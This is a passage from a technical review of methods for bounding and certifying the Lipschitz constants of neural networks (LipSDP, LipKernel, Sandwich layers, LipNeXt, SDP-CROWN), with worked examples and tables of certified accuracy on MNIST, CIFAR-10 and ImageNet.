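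With circular padding and no strides, using the kernel's Fourier transform can avoid this problem. If all positions share the same multipliers, Xₖ separates into one small matrix per frequency, and the recursion can run on each of them. For a network with kernel (1, 1), ReLU and kernel (1, −1) on an even number of pixels, ECLipsE-Fast gives √8 ≈ 2.83. This is lower than GLipSDP's 4 because Xₖ can differ between frequencies, but higher than the 2 from joint storage. The Fourier description, like state space, is therefore compact and can support an SDP-style bound, although zero padding, strides and maximum pooling would need extra work.

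### First-order methods for the large SDP

Another option is to keep LipSDP's large LMI and replace the solver. In 2024, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, turned LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem that gradient-type methods can solve. This works because an LMI that is slightly violated still gives a valid bound after a correction. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of the LipSDP matrix is −ε, and the differences at the input and after all the activations have a total squared norm of at most R‖d‖², where d is the input difference. Then

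‖y‖² ≤ (g² + εR) ‖d‖².

The algorithm can therefore minimize g² + εR without satisfying the LMI at every step. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with both multipliers equal to 1, g² = 0.9 is too low and gives a smallest eigenvalue of about −0.067. Neither ReLU's output changes by more than |d|, so R = 3 is sufficient, and the corrected bound is √(0.9 + 3 × 0.067) ≈ 1.05. This bound is valid and about 5% above the true constant.

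For a convolutional network, the matrix is still unrolled, but an eigenvalue algorithm only needs to multiply it by vectors. Software can do this by running the convolutions and their transposes, without storing the matrix. Wang and colleagues report estimates for ImageNet networks that are too large for interior-point methods with unrolled layers.

In deep networks, the correction can add a lot to the bound even when ε is tiny. This can happen when R is found by multiplying layer norms, which is simple but can give an enormous value. Iterative eigenvalue algorithms can also underestimate ε, so a rigorous certificate needs a guaranteed bound on the eigenvalue.

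### Kernel norms at ImageNet size

Kernel methods scaled to ImageNet much earlier. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* mentions that Miyato and colleagues had already trained an image generator on it with spectral normalization at every layer. No SDP method is nearly as fast as the norm computations by Delattre and colleagues, which work even on ResNet-152.

LipLT, another method that avoids SDPs, recovers some of the interaction between layers that the product bound ignores. It writes each ReLU as half its input plus a remainder. The remainder is half the absolute value of the input, so its Lipschitz constant is ½. For two linear layers with a ReLU between them, this gives the bound

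½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

The first term accounts for cancellation between the layers, and the sum never exceeds the product bound. For the kernels (1, 1) and (1, −1), the combined kernel is (1, 0, −1) with norm 2, so the bound is ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3. In this example, computing three spectral norms gives a tighter bound than GLipSDP, which solves an SDP and gives 4.

LipLT requires the norm of every run of consecutive layers, which means 171 norms for a chain of 18 layers. Each run of convolutions is itself a linear map, so power iteration can estimate its norm without an unrolled matrix or a state space realization. A certificate also requires an upper bound on the error of these estimates.

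## Training networks with a guaranteed bound, and what they certify

If a network's Lipschitz constant is large, even an exact bound certifies very little. *LipKernel*, by Pauli and colleagues, reports results for an ordinarily trained network that classifies 99.0% of MNIST test images correctly. Its Lipschitz constant is at least 221.7, so certifying a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, requires a margin above √2 × 221.7 × 0.14 ≈ 44. Its certified accuracy at this radius is 0.0%.

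A global constant also describes the most sensitive place in the input space, which may be far from any real image. Pauli and colleagues attacked the same network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps to raise the network's loss. At a radius of 1, the network still classified 69.5% of the images correctly. Accuracy hardly fell between radius 2 (61.9%) and radius 3 (59.6%), so the attack probably missed many adversarial examples. Even so, the network is probably more robust near real images than its global constant suggests.

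Researchers who want useful certificates therefore control the bound during training. They can add a penalty that pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal matrix, which has norm 1, but Brau and colleagues point out that this penalty competes with the classification loss, so it can't guarantee the bound. They can also rescale the weights after every training step to keep the product of the layer norms below a limit, as *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) does for a network that imitates a controller. Enforcing an LMI this way is much harder. Earlier training methods by Pauli and others used projections or barrier functions, which take a lot of computation.

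### Weights that satisfy the LMI automatically

In direct parameterization, the training algorithm adjusts unconstrained variables, and a fixed formula turns them into weights that satisfy the LMI for any values of those variables. Ordinary gradient descent therefore works without changes.

The formula relies on the Cayley transform. For any square matrix Y and any matrix Z with the same number of columns, let M = Y − Yᵀ + ZᵀZ and

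U = (I + M)⁻¹(I − M)  
V = 2Z(I + M)⁻¹.

Then UᵀU + VᵀV = I. If Y and Z are single numbers, Y cancels, and Z = ½ gives U = 0.6 and V = 0.8, whose squares add up to 1.

For a fully connected layer, let X₋ = L₋ᵀL₋ be the energy weight before the layer and X the one after it, as in GLipSDP. Wang and Manchester (2023) set

W = √2 Γ⁻¹VᵀL₋  
X = 2ΓUᵀUΓ,

where Γ is a free diagonal matrix with positive entries. The layer's LMI then holds with multipliers Λ = Γ². Wang and Manchester also proved the converse, that every weight matrix satisfying the LMI has this form, so training can search the whole permitted set.

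For a chain of two single-neuron layers with a prescribed bound of 1, Γ = 1 and the numbers above give a first weight of 0.8√2 ≈ 1.13. The formula also gives X = 0.72, which limits the second weight to √0.72 ≈ 0.85. The product of the weights is therefore at most 0.96, so the bound holds even though the first layer amplifies its input.

With several neurons, the LMI allows functions that norm limits on each layer exclude. Pauli and colleagues return to the network from the counterexample to LipSDP-Network, tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − ½, which approximates a cosine. Both of its layers have norm √2. If x changes by d, each tanh changes by an amount between 0 and d, so their difference changes by at most |d|. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, and the LMI certifies this bound.

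Suppose both layers must have norm at most 1. If neuron i has input weight bᵢ and output weight aᵢ, then Σ|aᵢbᵢ| ≤ 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. All the upward slope comes from neurons with a positive product aᵢbᵢ, and all the downward slope from those with a negative product. The magnitudes of the steepest upward and downward slopes therefore add up to at most 1, however many neurons the hidden layer has. The cosine has slopes close to 1 in both directions, so no such network can approximate it closely.

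### How LipKernel produces a kernel

For a convolutional layer, the LMI also contains the state space matrices and the storage matrix P. LipKernel first makes the part of the LMI without C and D positive definite. This part is

F = (P − AᵀPA, −AᵀPB)  
  (−BᵀPA, X₋ − BᵀPB).

If T = P⁻¹, the condition on F is equivalent to the Lyapunov inequality that T − ATAᵀ − BX₋⁻¹Bᵀ be positive definite. In one dimension, a solution is

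T = Σ Aᵏ (BX₋⁻¹Bᵀ + HᵀH + εI) (Aᵀ)ᵏ, where k runs from 0 upwards,

for any matrix H and any ε > 0. The product ATAᵀ is the same sum without its first term, so subtracting it from T leaves the expression in brackets.

For most systems this sum has infinitely many terms. In a convolution, every input leaves the state after r steps, so Aʳ = 0 (A is nilpotent) and the sum ends after r terms. A training program can therefore compute the sum exactly and differentiate it.

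LipKernel then factors F as L_FᵀL_F and sets (C, D) = √2 Γ⁻¹VᵀL_F, which produces the kernel because C and D contain all of its weights.

A layer with one channel, a two-weight kernel, a ReLU and a prescribed bound of 2 has X₋ = 4. If the free variable H gives P = 2, then F = 2I. With Γ = 1 and X = 1, the formula produces kernels on the circle K[0]² + K[1]² = 2, including (1, 1) and (1, −1). Other values of P give ellipses. For example, P = 1 gives K[0]²/3 + K[1]² = 1, which passes through (1.5, 0.5). Together, the ellipses cover essentially every two-weight kernel with norm at most 2.

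Pauli, Wang, Manchester and Allgöwer published this one-dimensional method in 2023. In control terms, T is a controllability Gramian, a matrix that measures how strongly inputs can move each state.

The step to images is harder because the two-dimensional Lyapunov equation has no general solution formula. Pauli and colleagues found one for convolutions using the structure of the Roesser realization. Its horizontal state doesn't depend on its vertical state, so LipKernel can construct P₂ first, calculate how strongly the horizontal state and the input drive the vertical state, and then construct P₁. The realization only shifts stored values in each direction, so both sums are again finite.

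In this version, all the kernel rows except K[0, ·] are free variables themselves. They affect P₁, and the Cayley transform then supplies the remaining row. Suppose the prescribed bound is 4, the second row of a 2 × 2 kernel is (1, 1), and the free variables give P₁ = 2 and P₂ = 8, the storage functions from the earlier example. With Γ = 1 and X = 1, the first row must satisfy

3K[0,0]² + 2K[0,0]K[0,1] + 3K[0,1]² = 8.

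The row (1, 1) satisfies the condition and gives the kernel of ones, whose norm is exactly 4. The row (√2, −√2) also satisfies it. A smaller first row would leave a larger X, which would allow larger weights in the next layer.

After training, Pauli and colleagues discard the storage matrices and run the kernel as a standard convolution. LipKernel allows zero padding, strides, dilation, and average and max pooling. Because it relies on the two-dimensional LMI, the bound it requires can exceed a layer's true norm. For example, the kernel with rows (1, 2, 1) and (1, −2, 1) has norm 4, but a single LipKernel layer can use it only if the prescribed bound exceeds √32 ≈ 5.66.

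Direct parameterization largely avoids the memory problem of interior-point solvers. Gradient descent can handle the roughly one million storage unknowns of a 3 × 3 layer with 512 channels. Each training step must still factor and invert blocks of F, which has 2,560 rows for this layer.

### Orthogonal and Sandwich layers

The main alternatives apply the Cayley transform to the kernel's Fourier transform. The orthogonal layers of Trockman and Kolter (2021) use the Cayley transform to turn the matrix at each frequency into a unitary matrix, the complex counterpart of an orthogonal one. With circular padding, the convolution then preserves the norm of every signal. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform can't produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1.

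The resulting kernel usually covers the whole image. For example, the kernel (0, ½) on four pixels has the Fourier transform ½, −j/2, −½ and j/2 at the frequencies 0, π/2, π and 3π/2. The Cayley transform uses only the imaginary parts and returns 1, j, 1 and −j, all of magnitude 1. Transforming back gives the kernel (½, −½, ½, ½), which has four nonzero weights although the original had only one.

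Sandwich layers, which Wang and Manchester introduced in the same 2023 paper, have the form

h ↦ √2 AᵀΨ ReLU(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bh + b),

where Ψ is diagonal and positive and AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. Here A and B are weight matrices unrelated to the state space matrices. Sandwich layers use the same activation constraint as LipKernel, but for convolutions they apply the Cayley transform at each frequency. The two methods therefore allow a fairly direct comparison of the Fourier and state space descriptions.

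The Fourier description is more expressive in one respect, because Sandwich layers can vary the energy weight X with frequency, whereas LipKernel uses the same X at every frequency. For example, the network with kernel (1, 1), ReLU and kernel (1, −1) has Lipschitz constant 2. The Sandwich form represents it with a bound of 2 when Ψ = √2 and B and A are the filters (½, ½) and (½, −½), because the filters' squared gains, (1 + cos ω)/2 and (1 − cos ω)/2, sum to 1 at every frequency. LipKernel can represent this network only with a bound of at least 4, because it uses separate storage for each layer.

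### The LipKernel experiments

Pauli and colleagues trained ReLU networks on MNIST images enlarged to 32 × 32 pixels. The first network, 2C2F, has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, 4 × 4 kernels and a stride of 2, followed by fully connected layers with 100 and 10 neurons. The second, 2CP2F, uses a stride of 1 and average pooling instead. They trained each network for 20 epochs and averaged the results over three initializations.

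On 2CP2F, the comparison is with almost-orthogonal layers (AOL; Prach and Lampert, 2022), a kernel method that rescales each channel using the mirror-image calculation described earlier.

In the table, "ratio found" is the largest ratio of output change to input change that Pauli and colleagues found. The last three columns give certified accuracy at each radius.

| Network | Bound | Method | Ratio found | Test accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
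|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2C2F | 1 | Orthogonal | 0.960 | 94.6% | 92.9% | 91.0% | 88.3% |
| 2C2F | 1 | Sandwich | 0.914 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| 2C2F | 1 | LipKernel | 0.952 | 96.6% | 95.6% | 94.3% | 92.6% |
| 2C2F | 2 | Orthogonal | 1.744 | 97.7% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| 2C2F | 2 | Sandwich | 1.703 | 98.9% | 98.2% | 97.0% | 95.4% |
| 2C2F | 2 | LipKernel | 1.703 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
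| 2C2F | 4 | Orthogonal | 2.894 | 98.8% | 97.4% | 94.4% | 88.6% |
| 2C2F | 4 | Sandwich | 2.969 | 99.3% | 98.4% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| 2C2F | 4 | LipKernel | 3.110 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| 2CP2F | 1 | AOL | 0.926 | 88.7% | 85.5% | 81.7% | 77.2% |
| 2CP2F | 1 | LipKernel | 0.759 | 91.7% | 88.0% | 83.1% | 77.3% |
| 2CP2F | 2 | AOL | 1.718 | 93.0% | 89.9% | 85.9% | 80.4% |
| 2CP2F | 2 | LipKernel | 1.312 | 94.9% | 91.1% | 85.4% | 77.8% |
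| 2CP2F | 4 | AOL | 2.939 | 95.9% | 92.4% | 86.2% | 76.3% |
| 2CP2F | 4 | LipKernel | 2.455 | 97.1% | 93.7% | 87.2% | 75.7% |

LipKernel beats the orthogonal layers throughout, but Sandwich is ahead of LipKernel at every bound and radius. Sandwich's lead at radius 108/255 grows from 1.2 points with a bound of 1 to 2.3 points with a bound of 4. With pooling, LipKernel has better test accuracy than AOL, but AOL certifies more images at the largest radius for bounds of 2 and 4. LipKernel's pooled networks also use less of their permitted bound. With a bound of 4, the largest ratio found is 2.455.

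The prescribed bound doesn't restrict which classifiers are possible. Multiplying the last layer by 4 turns a network with bound 1 into one with bound 4, but it also multiplies every margin by 4, so the certified radii stay the same. Training with different bounds still gives different results because the loss depends on the size of the scores. A higher bound lets the network reach a low loss with smaller certified radii.

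LipKernel's clearest advantage is its speed after training. Pauli and colleagues timed layers with random weights on a laptop, varying the number of channels, the image size and the kernel size. LipKernel took from under 1 millisecond to about 100 milliseconds. The orthogonal and Sandwich layers took from about 10 milliseconds to over 10 seconds, roughly 100 to 1,000 times longer. With LipKernel, a robot's control loop could update 100 times per second instead of once every ten seconds.

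Some of this difference probably comes from how Pauli and colleagues ran the Fourier layers. They describe these layers as computing matrix inverses during inference, but Brau and colleagues note that one can store the results after training. Each layer would then still need a Fourier transform and its inverse. AOL networks also run as ordinary convolutions, so state space isn't the only way to get this speed. Pauli and colleagues report no training times and measured accuracy only on MNIST.

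*LipSSM* (2026) extends LipKernel's condition for each layer to networks made of trained state space layers. These layers have a state even when the finished network runs, so the state space description is more natural for them than for convolutions.

### The best certified accuracy

The strongest published results on larger datasets come from networks that don't use state space realizations. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet and, for most radii, on CIFAR-10. Their network has no convolutions. Each block multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of the channels by one pixel in each direction, and multiplies by orthogonal matrices again. It then takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so the product bound is 1.

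To keep the matrices orthogonal, the training algorithm multiplies each one by a small rotation instead of adding an update to it. The exact rotation is a matrix exponential, but because the updates are small, the first few terms of its series are usually enough. The algorithm corrects the accumulated error once per epoch.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel circular convolution preserves the norm only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The kernel (½, −½, ½, ½) from the orthogonal layer example is a counterexample on four pixels. The proof treats an inequality as an equality, but the result holds for kernels up to about half as wide as the image, which includes most kernels in practice.

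The table compares LipNeXt with four earlier designs on CIFAR-10, all trained without extra data. SLL (Araujo and colleagues, 2023) adds a rescaled ReLU layer to a skip connection. BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses matrix reflections in the Fourier domain.

| Model | Parameters | Test accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal layers | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
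| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, sandwich layers certify 35.3% of the images at 36/255, compared with 29.2% for orthogonal layers and 44.1% for the large LipNeXt. The comparison doesn't include LipKernel.

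On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters has 57.0% test accuracy and certifies 41.2% of the images at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, certifies 37.6% without extra data and 40.7% with generated images. A separate model that Hu and colleagues trained for a radius of 1 certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier design that penalizes the product bound.

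Differences in training can matter more than the type of layer. Adding generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set raises BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3%. In the same setting, networks built from seven kinds of layer, including orthogonal layers, SLL and plain layers with a penalty on their norms, all reach between 76.4% and 78.3%. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reaches 81.7%. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

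We therefore can't judge from these accuracies how well the state space approach would do on CIFAR-10. A fair test would be to train LipKernel with the same loss, data and network size as BRONet or LipNeXt, but no published work appears to have done this.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) identifies randomized smoothing as the alternative to Lipschitz networks with comparable l2 results. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing needs thousands of network evaluations per image and still leaves a small chance of a false certificate.

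Software errors can also make certificates from Lipschitz networks wrong. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in a certifier called GloRo. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58 although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Brau and colleagues add that because LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, its bound depends on rounding errors throughout the calculation.

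### The product bound during training

LipNeXt's results are consistent with Kuang and colleagues' argument for the product bound. Their training method minimizes the ordinary loss plus μ times the product bound, and periodically multiplies μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target. If the bound is 20 and the target is 10, μ doubles, and the next training steps penalize the bound twice as heavily.

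The cosine-and-sine activation has slopes −sin x and cos x, whose squares add up to 1, so it preserves the size of small changes, whereas ReLU removes small changes to negative inputs. The pair can also replace biases, because a shifted sine is a weighted sum of sin x and cos x. If two sine neurons cancel because of their biases, writing them this way makes their weights cancel, so the product bound reflects the cancellation.

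Kuang and colleagues also trained autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it. They limited the Lipschitz constant to 1 in a learned norm. With 32 numbers per image, the new activation gave a squared error of 0.01328, compared with 0.01724 for principal component analysis (the best linear method), 0.01910 for Sandwich, and 0.01909 for ReLU with the same training method. The new activation had the lowest error at all five compressed sizes, 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis.

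This is good evidence that the product bound doesn't have to prevent a network from fitting its data. The ReLU result shows that penalizing the bound isn't enough by itself. In their main classification comparison, Kuang and colleagues report training loss and test accuracy but not certified accuracy, so the comparison doesn't establish an advantage for certification.

### Certifying one image at a time

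Local methods examine the network only within a given distance of one image, where many ReLUs stay on or stay off. Linear bound propagation replaces each remaining ReLU with straight lines above and below it, then combines the lines layer by layer into a bound on the margin.

Standard bound propagation is loose under the l2 norm. It encloses the ball of allowed changes in a box, and with n input values, the box's corners are √n times as far from the image as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a semidefinite program (SDP) to derive a formula for the ball itself, so it doesn't need to solve an SDP for each image.

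For f(x) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the disc of radius 1, the standard method gives the lower bound −½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1, whose minimum on the disc is about −1.71. The new formula replaces the constant 1 with 1/√2, which raises the minimum of the bound to −√2 ≈ −1.41, the true minimum of f.

Chiu and colleagues tested nine networks on 200 images each. They first retrained them all to have a small product bound, because otherwise there would have been little l2 robustness to certify. The table gives each method's certified accuracy. The attack column gives an upper limit on certified accuracy, based on how many images survived a PGD attack.

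| Network | Radius | Standard propagation | Product bound | LipSDP | SDP-CROWN | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.0 | 1.5% | 29% | 30.5% | 32.5% | 54% |
| ConvSmall, MNIST | 0.3 | 0% | 77.5% | 78.5% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| CNN-C, CIFAR-10 | 24/255 | 24.5% | 36.5% | 38.5% | 42.5% | 47% |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2.5% | 47.5% | too slow | 63.5% | 72.5% |

On every network where LipSDP finished, it certified at most 2 percentage points more images than the product bound. This supports the argument by Kuang and colleagues that training can make the product bound much tighter. A tighter global bound, from state space or any other description, may therefore add little to the certified accuracy of networks trained this way. Local analysis added more, up to 16.5 points over the product bound on the two larger CIFAR-10 networks, CNN-B and ConvLarge.

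The local method takes much longer per image. On ConvLarge, SDP-CROWN needed an average of 73 seconds per image on one graphics processor, so certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take more than eight days. Computing the product bound took 1.2 seconds in total, and each certificate then needs one evaluation of the network.
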